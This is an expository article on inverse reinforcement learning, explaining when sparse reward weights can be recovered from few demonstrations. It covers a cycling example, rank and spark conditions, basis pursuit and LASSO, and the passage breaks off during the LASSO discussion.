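# Recovering sparse rewards from demonstrations when features outnumber trajectories

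## Rewards, demonstrations and candidate features

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the inverse problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and identified its main difficulty, which is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. The difficulty grows when the reward might depend on any of several hundred measurable properties and the observer has only a handful of recordings. If only a few of the properties matter, however, statistical methods that select a few variables from many (LASSO is the best known) may be able to find them.

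### A small navigation problem

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A cyclist rides to work through a small town. The states are the junctions, and the actions are the roads out of each junction. From home she can take the main road to work, which has two 1 km stretches, both with heavy traffic and the second uphill. Or she can take the canal path, which has a 1 km stretch and then a 2 km stretch, both flat, quiet and under trees. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, here one morning's ride. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible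 action. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, with later steps counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, the reward on the second stretch counts nine tenths as much as the reward on the first.

The usual simplification is to treat the reward as a weighted sum of features. A candidate feature is a measurable property of a state, action or trajectory that the reward might depend on. If φ is the list of feature values at a step and w the list of reward weights, the reward for that step is

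r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

Adding up each feature along a trajectory, with the discount, gives the trajectory's feature counts. For the two routes at γ = 0.9 they are:

| Candidate feature | Main road | Canal path |
|---|---|---|
| Length in km | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Heavy traffic | 1.9 | 0 |
| Hill | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shade | 0 | 1.9 |

Suppose the cyclist's weights are −1 for each kilometre, −3 for each stretch of heavy traffic, and zero for hills and shade. The main road is then worth −1.9 − 5.7 = −7.6 and the canal path −2.8, so she takes the canal path.

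The feature expectations of a policy π, usually written μ(π), are the average feature counts under that policy. A cyclist who tossed a fair coin each morning to choose her route would have an expected length of 2.35, halfway between the lengths of the two routes. Because the reward is linear, the value of any policy is w·μ(π), as Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

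Four symbols recur. The number of candidate features is d, the number of features with non-zero weight is k, and the number of recorded trajectories is n. In the town d = 4 and k = 2, and an observer who has watched one ride has n = 1. The fourth symbol, λ, is the strength of the charge that LASSO and its relatives put on large weights. (Abbeel and Ng's own notation differs: their k is the number of features and their m the number of trajectories.)

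### Two meanings of "sparse"

A sparse reward vector is a weight vector w whose number of non-zero entries, k, is much smaller than its dimension, d. In ordinary reinforcement learning, "sparse rewards" refers instead to rewards that seldom arrive. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) deals with tasks that give a reward of one for entering a goal state and zero for every other step. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) distinguish spatial sparsity, where few actions earn a high reward, from temporal sparsity, where reward comes only after a long run of actions. Both make it hard for a learner to find the reward by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning poses a different problem, because the observer never sees the reward that someone else is already earning.

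The cyclist's weight vector contains zeros, yet every stretch of road gives her a negative reward. Conversely, a single reward at the end of a long task could depend on a hundred features of the final state. Sparse weights and sparse rewards do sometimes coincide. Abbeel and Ng ran experiments on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square blocks, with one feature per block to mark whether the agent was inside it. They set each block's weight to zero with probability 0.9, so most of the weights were zero and most of the grid gave no reward.

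### Imitating, explaining and recovering

Someone who watches the cyclist may only want to imitate her, either by reproducing her behaviour or by doing as well as she does. This need not involve a reward. In behaviour cloning, a learner uses supervised learning to fit a direct mapping from states to actions. Abbeel and Ng argue against blind copying with the example of highway driving, where the expert's exact path is of little use because the traffic pattern is different each time.

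A more demanding aim is to explain the behaviour by finding a reward under which no other route is better than the canal path. Many sets of weights besides the cyclist's real ones meet this condition. For example, weights of −1 per kilometre, +2 for shade and zero for traffic give the main road a score of −1.9 and the canal path +1.0. A strong dislike of hills would also explain the choice, as would weights of zero for every feature, since all routes would then be equally good. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives this degenerate case as one reason why recovering the agent's exact weights is an ill-posed problem.

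Recovering the weights means finding the ones the cyclist actually has, which matters when the town changes. Suppose the council opens a new road of two 1 km stretches, quiet and flat but without trees. The road is worth −1.9 to both the cyclist who dislikes traffic and the cyclist who likes shade. The first values the canal path at −2.8 and switches to the new road, while the second values the canal path at +1.0 and stays on it. Before the new road opened, both took the canal path, so we could not have told them apart however many rides we observed.

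Economists have long wanted to recover rewards so that they can predict how people would behave under new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of the Danish car market, where taxes on new cars had been very high for so long that past data offered almost no variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. The study's economists estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. A model that only reproduced the old behaviour could not have made these predictions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates imitation from reward recovery, measuring the first by the distance between two distributions of trajectories and the second by the error in the parameters.

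### Why matching feature expectations is enough for imitation

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can imitate an expert without recovering the weights, and the argument takes one line. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. The difference in value between the two policies is then

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

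The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The second step requires w to have length at most 1, which Abbeel and Ng ensure by assuming that the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. The bound holds for every permitted w, so the learner does almost as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, without knowing that reward.

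The algorithm that finds such a policy uses reward weights only as an intermediate step. It starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, solves the ordinary reinforcement learning problem for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the collection. It stops when the widest margin is no more than ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Following a mixture means drawing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout. The policies in the mixture may be optimal for quite different weight vectors, so the mixture need not come from optimizing a single reward. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations, "not on recovering the true underlying reward function".

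Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation supports this. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm used 15 features to produce a controller that visibly imitated each style. The instruction for the "nasty" style was only to hit as many cars as possible. The learned weights do put the largest value on collisions (0.234), but all six of the weights that Abbeel and Ng report for this style are non-zero, including −0.110 for driving off the road on the left. That weight is sensible for a driver who wants to hit cars, since there are none off the road. But a search for the few features that matter has to avoid such weights, because they credit a correlated feature with part of the real feature's effect. The experiment had no true reward, so nobody can say how far off the weights were.

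### Long lists of features, short lists of demonstrations

A feature missing from the list cannot receive a weight. Imitation can tolerate this. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the listed features by some leftover amount in each state, Abbeel and Ng's policy falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest leftover. But the true reward cannot be recovered without the missing feature. An observer who left shade off the list would credit the shade-loving cyclist with a dislike of traffic, and more mornings of the same ride would not correct the mistake. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) consider it impossible, for most real tasks, to specify every potentially relevant feature in advance, and they report that even expert designers find the choice hard. The natural response is to list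 many features and hope that the method gives the irrelevant ones a weight of zero.

Long lists of candidate features are also easy to produce. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on teaching robots from human preferences, allows for features that a designer writes by hand, that a system learns, or that a large language model proposes from a description of the task. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, build theirs from the state variables and their second-order and third-order terms. Such lists grow fast, since 17 state variables have 153 second-order terms (squares and pairwise products) and 969 third-order terms. The rewards their selection procedure produced had between 10 and 20 parameters.

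A person usually has to provide each demonstration, which Bobu and colleagues call laborious, and a single demonstration can fit many different preferences. In their example, someone guides a robot arm to keep a cup of liquid away from a laptop, but the robot could equally conclude that the person wanted the cup upright or liked curved movements. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also starts from the observation that demonstrations can leave important features underspecified. Ordinary linear regression overfits when the candidate features far outnumber the trajectories, which Baimukashev and colleagues say is often the case for high-dimensional states.

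Some applications have more data. Ziebart and colleagues had about 13,000 taxi trips in Pittsburgh and only 22 path features. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route choice for Google Maps, used 110 million trips but had 360 million parameters, more than three per trip.

Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to know the support, the set of features with non-zero weights. They compared their algorithm using all 64 features with a version given only the features that carried a reward, but not the size of their weights. The second version needed fewer expert trajectories to perform well. In practice the support is unknown, and Abbeel and Ng listed automatic feature selection among the open problems.

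### Two kinds of expert

An observer's inferences also depend on how the demonstrator chooses actions based on their values. An optimal expert always takes an action of the highest value. If the cyclist is optimal and rides along the canal every morning, her choices give the observer inequalities on the weights, which show that the canal path is worth at least as much to her as the main road, but not how much more.

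A softmax expert sometimes takes worse actions, but takes better ones with exponentially higher probability. In Ziebart and colleagues' model, when actions have deterministic outcomes, two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and the odds between unequal ones depend on the difference in reward. With the traffic-averse weights, the gap in reward is 4.8, and a softmax cyclist would take the main road about once in 120 rides. With the shade-loving weights, the gap is 2.9, and she would take it about once in 19. Exact choice probabilities therefore give equations, whereas the optimal expert's choices gave only inequalities, but estimating probabilities this small takes many rides.

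Economists usually attribute the lapses to passing circumstances that the chooser sees and the observer does not, such as a puddle on the towpath, rather than to mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that this interpretation leads to the same formula, and that the softmax expert becomes the optimal expert as the scale of the unseen influences shrinks to zero.

Even a perfectly observed softmax expert does not close the gap between explaining and recovering. Rawat and Rust give a reward that anyone can write down without further analysis, the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes each action. An agent with this reward reproduces the expert's choices exactly. But with the scale of the unseen influences set to 1,

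log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, V is the value of a state and s′ is the next state. The right-hand side is the true reward plus a term that depends on where the roads lead. Change the roads, and an agent with the logarithmic reward may no longer choose as the expert would.

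## What a demonstration says about the reward weights

A recorded choice is evidence about the reward only when compared with the choices the demonstrator passed up. If the canal path were the only way to work, a thousand rides would reveal nothing about what the cyclist values. When there is an alternative, the comparison puts a condition on the reward weights. The form of that condition depends on the kind of expert and on whether the observer knows her exact choice probabilities or has only a sample of her choices.

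### Inequalities from an optimal expert

Suppose an optimal expert takes action a in state s. Write μ(s,a) for the expected feature counts from taking a and then following her policy. The value of a is then w·μ(s,a), and she would not take it if some other action b were worth more. So for every available b,

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0.

Ng and Russell derived this condition for an observer who knows the whole policy. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to just the states and actions that a demonstration contains. For the cyclist, subtracting the main road's feature counts from the canal path's gives (0.9, −1.9, −0.9, 1.9), so one ride shows that

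0.9w_length − 1.9w_traffic − 0.9w_hill + 1.9w_shade ≥ 0.

Each inequality restricts the weight vectors to one side of a plane through the origin. The vectors that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone that includes the zero vector, since any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) allow only weight vectors of length 1, which excludes the zero vector and fixes the scale. Their example is a delivery robot penalized for both mud and extra steps. If the robot takes two extra steps to get around some mud, crossing the mud must be at least as bad as two steps. If it later drives through mud to save a four-step detour, crossing can be no worse than four steps. Crossing is actually as bad as three steps, but the two demonstrations are consistent with any value from two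 to four.

More demonstrations narrow the cone but do not usually reduce it to a single direction, because if the true weights strictly satisfy a finite set of inequalities, so do all weights close enough to them. Ties are the exception. If an optimal expert sometimes takes a and sometimes b in the same state, the expert must value them equally, so the two opposite inequalities combine into an equation.

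### Equations from a softmax expert

In a single choice among routes with feature counts x₁, x₂ and so on, a softmax expert takes route i with probability proportional to exp(w·x_i). Dividing the probabilities of two routes and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds of i against j = w·(x_i − x_j).

The traffic-averse cyclist's log-odds for the canal path are 4.8. An observer who knew this number exactly could replace "≥ 0" in her inequality with "= 4.8". The equation would rule out the shade-loving cyclist with a weight of +2 for shade, whose log-odds are 2.9, but not one with a weight of +3, because −0.9 + 5.7 is also 4.8. It would also fix the scale of the weights relative to the size of the unseen influences on the cyclist's choice, since doubling every weight would double the log-odds.

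In a longer task, the value of an action also depends on where it leads. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the equation for this case. Let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] be the reward for action a plus the discounted value of the next state. The softmax expert takes a with probability exp Q(s,a), divided by the sum of exp Q(s,b) over all actions b. The logarithm of that sum is V(s), the value of the state to such an expert. Taking logarithms of the probability therefore gives

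log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s),

which is the identity behind Rawat and Rust's logarithmic reward. With r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), the right-hand side is linear in the weights and the state values together. An observer who knows the policy and the transition probabilities thus has one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are the d weights and one value per state.

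It is possible to eliminate the state values. In Cao and colleagues' formulation, the softmax expert maximises the reward plus the entropy of her choices, which measures how random they are. The value of a state is therefore w·μ(s) + h(s), where μ(s) is the feature expectation starting from s and h(s) is the expected discounted entropy, which the observer can compute without knowing the reward. Substituting this and subtracting the equation for action b from the equation for action a leaves

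w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) = log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] − γ(E_a[h] − E_b[h]),

where E_a[h] is the expected value of h in the state that follows a. The observer can compute everything on the right. On the left, w multiplies the same kind of difference in feature expectations as it did for the optimal expert. These differences are the rows of the measurement matrix A. If y is the list of right-hand sides, the evidence is Aw = y for a softmax expert with known probabilities and Aw ≥ 0 for an optimal one.

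### Likelihoods from recorded trajectories

Observers rarely know the exact probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that one can estimate them by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, and that the estimates converge if she keeps returning to every state. A handful of trajectories will visit most states once or not at all. The usual alternative is to score each candidate weight vector by how probable it makes the recorded choices:

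L(w) = sum of log π_w(a|s) over all recorded pairs (s,a),

where π_w is the softmax policy for weights w.

If the observer has recorded 20 rides, all along the canal, the traffic-averse weights give this record a probability of 0.85 and the shade-loving weights (with +2 for shade) give it 0.34. The record is therefore about two and a half times as probable under the traffic-averse weights. Larger weights would fit even better, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the routes grows. It has no maximum at any finite set of weights until the cyclist takes the main road at least once. With +3 for shade, the shade-loving weights give every possible record exactly the same probability as the traffic-averse weights do. Weight vectors that satisfy the same equations produce the same choice probabilities, so no number of rides can distinguish them.

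### Two exact equations, five candidate features

A slightly larger example shows how much room exact equations can leave. A softmax expert makes one choice among three routes, which have these feature counts:

| Route | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual choice | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative Q | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

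Subtracting each alternative from the usual choice gives the two rows of A, (1, −1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1, −1, 0). Suppose the observer knows that the log-odds against each alternative are exactly 1, which means that the expert takes her usual route about 58% of the time and each of the others about 21%. The equations are

w₁ − w₂ + w₅ = 1
−w₂ + w₃ − w₄ = 1.

One solution is w = (0, −1, 0, 0, 0), which means the expert dislikes feature 2 and is indifferent to the rest. Another is w = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which means she likes features 3 and 5 and is indifferent to feature 2. Both reproduce her probabilities perfectly, as do their average, (0, −½, ½, 0, ½), and (1, 0, 0, −1, 0), which gives no weight to features 3 or 5.

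The weights w₁, w₂ and w₄ can take any values, with w₃ = 1 + w₂ + w₄ and w₅ = 1 + w₂ − w₁, so the solutions form a three-dimensional family. Only one of them has a single non-zero weight, but whether a sparsest solution is unique depends on A. Observing a new choice could distinguish the first two explanations. If two routes were identical except for an extra unit of feature 2 in one, the expert who dislikes that feature would favour the route without the extra unit with log-odds of 1, while the expert who likes features 3 and 5 would be indifferent.

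### The rank rule

The rank of A is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a combination of the rest. If Aw = y has a solution, its solutions form a flat set of dimension d − rank(A), which gives the example its 5 − 2 = 3 free directions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same count for unrestricted rewards, where every transition has its own unknown number. The solution is unique only when the rank equals d, a condition that *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) states for inverse problems with linear conditions in general. Inequalities and estimated probabilities are weaker evidence than exact equations, so any observer of these choices is left with at least d − rank(A) free directions.

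A similar test works if the state values stay in the system as unknowns. When every state and action has its own unknown reward, Cao and colleagues count one free direction per state, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one and so supply one number fewer than there are actions. Restricting the reward to a list of features removes this freedom if no combination of the features equals a reward that a change in the state values could absorb (a case of potential shaping). *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) expresses this as a condition on ranks. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the test for two softmax experts who share a reward but have different surroundings or discount factors. The observer stacks both experts'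 equations and checks whether the rank matches the number of unknowns, which is d weights plus two values per state.

None of these conditions involves the number of trajectories, n. A single trajectory with 50 decisions and four actions at each can supply up to 150 rows of A, while a second ride along the canal only duplicates an existing row. The repetition improves the estimate of y if the expert is softmax, without changing the rank, and adds nothing if the expert is optimal. So having fewer trajectories than features does not by itself prevent recovery, although it does if each trajectory contributes only one comparison.

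Brown and Niekum use this in an algorithm that picks demonstrations for a teacher. It lists the inequalities that define the expert's policy, discards the redundant ones, and repeatedly adds the trajectory that covers the most remaining inequalities. On 9 by 9 grids with eight features, it chose 17 state–action pairs on average, and a learner given those pairs took a wrong action in under 1% of states. An earlier algorithm instead chose demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the cone. It stopped after five to eight pairs, and its learners took a wrong action in 19% to 31% of states. One reason is that a tie flattens the cone to zero volume even though a subspace of weights remains.

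Volume is still a useful measure when there are no ties. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) measures the value of a comparison in bits. A comparison that rules out half of the remaining weight vectors is worth one bit, one that rules out three quarters is worth two, and one that repeats known information is worth none. The number of bits needed to get close to the true weights grows in proportion to d, so each candidate feature adds to it, even one whose true weight is zero.

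### The recovery matrix

Control engineers call this problem inverse optimal control and usually study it with continuous movements and with costs instead of rewards. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a rank test for whether a segment of one trajectory is enough to determine the weights.

If controls are continuous and the recorded movement is optimal, no tiny change to a control can lower the total cost, so the derivative of the cost with respect to each control is zero. This derivative is linear in the weights, so each control at each step gives one linear equation. But when the observer sees only a segment of the movement, a change within it also affects costs after the segment ends. Jin and colleagues represent these later effects with a vector called the costate, which measures how the remaining cost would change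 if the state at the end of the segment were slightly different. They solve for the costate along with the weights.

With d candidate features, q state variables and m controls recorded over ℓ steps, the equations are

H·(w, c) = 0,

where c is the costate, a list of q numbers. The recovery matrix H has mℓ rows and d + q columns, and the observer can compute it from the recorded segment, the known dynamics and the derivatives of the features. As long as the list contains every feature that matters, the true weights and costate solve the equation, so the rank of H can be at most d + q − 1. If it reaches that number, only one direction is left, and every non-zero solution is a multiple of the true one. Irrelevant features then get a weight of exactly zero without any L1 penalty. If the rank rises to d + q, no non-zero weights fit, which suggests that an important feature is missing from the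 list.

Each step adds at most m to the rank, so the segment needs at least (d + q − 1)/m steps. Jin and colleagues first tried the test on a simulated system with two state variables, one control and three features, where the minimum is four steps. The rank reached its limit after exactly four steps, and the estimated weights were correct from then on. An earlier method that ignores the costate needed 30 steps when the recording began at the start of the movement, and every remaining step when it began later.

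They then added a fourth candidate feature. When it was the cube of the control, which had no effect on the true cost, the rank still reached its limit. When it was twice the square of the control, the rank stayed one below the limit however long the recording was, because the list already contained the square and any split of the weight between the two features fits equally well. A longer candidate list is more likely to include every relevant feature, but also more likely to include two that cannot be distinguished using the data.

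The largest test simulated a two-jointed robot arm making a 100-step movement. The true cost depended on three features of the joint torques, and Jin and colleagues added up to nine irrelevant features and a little measurement noise. Rank is very sensitive to small errors, as Rolland and colleagues also warn, so the test used a threshold on singular values instead. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it responds in different directions, and a value of zero marks a free direction. Jin and colleagues stopped recording once the second-smallest singular value was at least 45 times the smallest. The averages below cover only the successful estimates.

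| Candidate features | Minimum steps without noise | Average steps used | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12.2 | 0.42% |
| 5 | 4 | 14.7 | 0.97% |
| 7 | 5 | 25.7 | 0.87% |
| 9 | 6 | 36.0 | 0.86% |
| 12 | 8 | 45.5 | 0.91% |

The irrelevant features reduced accuracy only slightly, but nine of them nearly quadrupled the length of recording needed. The feature list was also short. With two torques and 100 steps, H has 200 rows, so even a perfect recording of the whole movement could determine the weights of at most 197 features. Below the required rank, the method cannot distinguish between solutions, and the observer needs a further assumption, such as sparsity.

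A longer recording will not always raise the rank. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026; a different Jin) studies a controller that replans at every step and carries out only the first action. Because its dynamics are linear and its costs quadratic, each action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. With m controls and q state variables, m(q + 1) numbers describe this function completely, so data can determine at most m(q + 1) unknown cost parameters. For one control and one state variable the limit is two, so a cost with three unknown parameters stays ambiguous however long the recording is.

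Even below that limit, a new state helps only if it lies outside the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the states already observed. Cost functions that fit the recorded actions can predict different actions only outside this flat, so observing the controller at another state within it cannot rule any of them out.

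## When a few exact measurements determine a sparse vector

The rank rule requires d independent rows because it allows the reward weights to be any d numbers. If only k of the weights are non-zero, far fewer rows may be enough. For example, if only five of 200 candidate features have non-zero weights, ten rows can be enough, although the rank rule requires 200.

The theory behind this comes from signal processing, where engineers reconstruct signals from fewer measurements than unknowns. *Introduction to Compressed Sensing* (Davenport, Duarte and colleagues) mentions that this made children's MRI scans seven times faster without losing diagnostic quality. If the observer knows a softmax expert's choice probabilities exactly, they provide data of the same form, Aw = y. From here on, m is the number of rows of A (no longer the number of controls) and is smaller than d.

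### The spark of a matrix

Each column of A lists how much one candidate feature differs between the expert's choice and each alternative. A set of columns is linearly dependent if they can be multiplied by numbers, not all zero, and added to give zero. The spark of A is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. It is 1 if some feature never differs between the options, and 2 if every feature differs somewhere but one feature's differences are a constant multiple of another's.

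Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that the measurements uniquely determine every k-sparse weight vector exactly when the spark of A is greater than 2k. Davenport and colleagues give the full proof. Suppose the spark exceeds 2k and two weight vectors w and w′, each with at most k non-zero entries, fit the same data. Then A(w − w′) = 0. The difference w − w′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so a combination of at most 2k columns of A equals zero. Since no 2k columns are linearly dependent, every entry of the difference must be zero, and w = w′.

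If the spark is 2k or less, some non-zero vector h with at most 2k non-zero entries satisfies Ah = 0. We can split those entries between two vectors, w and w′, with at most k in each, and reverse the signs of the entries in w′. Then h = w − w′, so Aw = Aw′. Two different k-sparse rewards produce the same data, so no method can tell which is true.

Any m + 1 columns with m entries each are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1. It can exceed 2k only if m ≥ 2k, which is why five features require ten rows. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) note that a matrix with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution reaches the maximum spark with probability 1. Ten such rows would identify any reward with five non-zero weights, whether there were 200 candidate features or 20,000. They also show that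 a solution with fewer than spark(A)/2 non-zero weights must be the sparsest one.

The expert who chose among three routes gives the observer a much worse matrix. The equations were w₁ − w₂ + w₅ = 1 and −w₂ + w₃ − w₄ = 1, so the columns are (1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Features 1 and 5 have identical columns, so the spark is 2 and the theorem guarantees nothing, even for k = 1. An expert who likes only feature 1 and an expert who likes only feature 5 would make this choice with the same probabilities, so no statistical method can tell them apart. Liking feature 3 is likewise indistinguishable from disliking feature 4 by the same amount. Removing features 4 and 5 would raise the spark to 3 and make every one-feature reward identifiable, but the observer would then mistake an expert who liked feature 5 for one who liked feature 1.

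The theorem covers all k-sparse vectors at once, so particular data can still have a unique sparsest answer when the spark is low. Here y = (1, 1), and only feature 2's column is proportional to y, so "dislikes feature 2" is the only explanation with a single non-zero weight.

### Searching through supports

Finding that explanation took five checks. In general, an observer would try each feature alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on, solving a small system of equations for each. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five features out of 200. A computer that checks a million per second would get through them in 42 minutes, but it would need about 700 years for ten features out of 200.

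A search method that is fast for every system of equations is unlikely to exist. Kutyniok (2012) points out in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every instance quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This difficulty concerns the worst matrices. Donoho and Tanner (2006) report in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* that linear programming, a standard and fast technique, does find the sparsest solution for certain "typical" systems of equations.

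Computing the spark is no easier than finding the sparsest solution, according to Bruckstein and colleagues. A cheap substitute is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two columns. With 200 features this takes 19,900 comparisons. The spark is at least 1 + 1/μ, so a k-sparse solution is certainly the sparsest if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The coherence test is a pessimistic substitute for the spark. With 50 rows, the spark can be as high as 51, which is enough for k = 25. But 200 columns with 50 entries each cannot all be close to perpendicular. Kutyniok gives a lower bound that puts their coherence at 0.12 or more, so the coherence test cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than four features.

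### Replacing the count with a sum

Basis pursuit, which Chen, Donoho and Saunders proposed in the 1990s, replaces the number of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values:

minimise |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d| subject to Aw = y.

Writing each weight as the difference of two non-negative numbers turns this into a linear program, because the sum, the equations and the sign restrictions are then all linear. Standard software handles thousands of features.

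The case of two features and one equation shows why minimising the sum of absolute weights tends to produce zeros. The weight vectors with |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ c form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. As c grows from zero, the diamond first touches the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 at the corner (0, 1), where one weight is zero. Minimising the sum of squares corresponds to growing a circle instead, which first touches the same line at (0.4, 0.8), where neither weight is zero. The diamond meets a line along a whole edge only if the two are parallel, as with w₁ + w₂ = 1. There the two features have identical columns, and every way of dividing the weight of 1 between them gives the same |w₁| + |w₂|.

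In the five-feature example, "dislikes feature 2" has an absolute sum of 1, "likes features 3 and 5" has a sum of 2, and their average has a sum of 1.5. The equations require w₁ + w₅ and w₃ − w₄ both to equal 1 + w₂, so every solution has a sum of at least |w₂| + 2|1 + w₂|. This bound is smallest at w₂ = −1, where it equals 1, so basis pursuit returns "dislikes feature 2". Minimising the sum of squares instead gives (0.25, −0.5, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25), in which every feature has a nonzero weight.

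Basis pursuit has recovered the expert's reward exactly if she dislikes feature 2, but if she likes features 3 and 5, it has returned a wrong reward that fits her choice probabilities perfectly, and the observer could not detect the error from the data. An exhaustive search would make the same mistake, because the wrong reward is sparser. Her true reward in this case has k = 2, so a guarantee needs at least four rows, and the choice supplied only two.

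### The null space property

The null space of A is the set of vectors h with Ah = 0. If w is the true weight vector, every other solution of the equations is w + h for some non-zero h in the null space. Let S be the true support. Adding h can lower the absolute weights inside S by at most the sum of |h_i| over S. Outside S, where the true weights are zero, it adds exactly the sum of |h_i|. So w is the cheapest solution if every non-zero h in the null space satisfies

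(sum of |h_i| inside S) < (sum of |h_i| outside S).

A matrix A has the null space property of order k if this inequality holds for every set S of k features. Kutyniok states that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if and only if A has this property. The property is necessary because, if some h violates the inequality for some S, basis pursuit can fail when the true reward's weights equal h inside S and zero outside. Subtracting h from that reward gives a different solution whose ℓ1 norm is no larger.

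In the five-feature example, every h in the null space satisfies h₂ = h₁ + h₅ and h₂ = h₃ − h₄. The absolute values of the other four entries therefore add up to at least 2|h₂|, so the inequality holds for S = {2}. Basis pursuit will recover any reward that depends on feature 2 alone, whatever the size of the weight. For S = {3, 5}, the inequality fails at h = (0, 1, 1, 0, 1), where the absolute values add up to 2 inside S and 1 outside. Subtracting this h from "likes features 3 and 5" gives "dislikes feature 2".

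If the coherence condition k < ½(1 + 1/μ) holds, the true vector is the unique solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm as well as the unique sparsest one. Orthogonal matching pursuit is also guaranteed to recover it under this condition. This greedy method repeatedly adds the feature that best matches the unexplained part of y, then refits the weights of all the features chosen so far.

### LASSO and soft-thresholding

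Basis pursuit requires the equations to hold exactly, which makes little sense once y contains estimation errors. LASSO, which Tibshirani introduced in 1996, tolerates some misfit in return for smaller weights. It minimises

½‖y − Aw‖² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The L1 penalty λ sets how LASSO trades off fitting the measurements against keeping the L1 norm of the weights small. If λ is large enough, every weight is zero. As λ approaches zero, LASSO's answer approaches that of basis pursuit, provided the equations have a solution.

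The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the columns of A are perpendicular and have length 1. Without a penalty, the best weight for feature j is z_j, the inner product of its column with y. LASSO moves z_j towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if it reaches it, an operation called soft-thresholding. With λ = 0.3, a weight of 2 becomes 1.7, a weight of −0.5 becomes −0.2, and a weight of 0.2 becomes exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would shrink all three by the same proportion, so none would become zero. For other matrices, one common algorithm alternates between a small step that reduces the squared error and soft-thresholding.

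*On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (Zhao and Yu, 2006) uses a test of whether a weight vector w is a LASSO solution. Let r = y − Aw be the part of y that the weights leave unexplained, and let a_j be the column of A for feature j. Then a_j·r must equal λ times the sign of the weight for every feature with a non-zero weight, and must lie between −λ and λ for every other feature.

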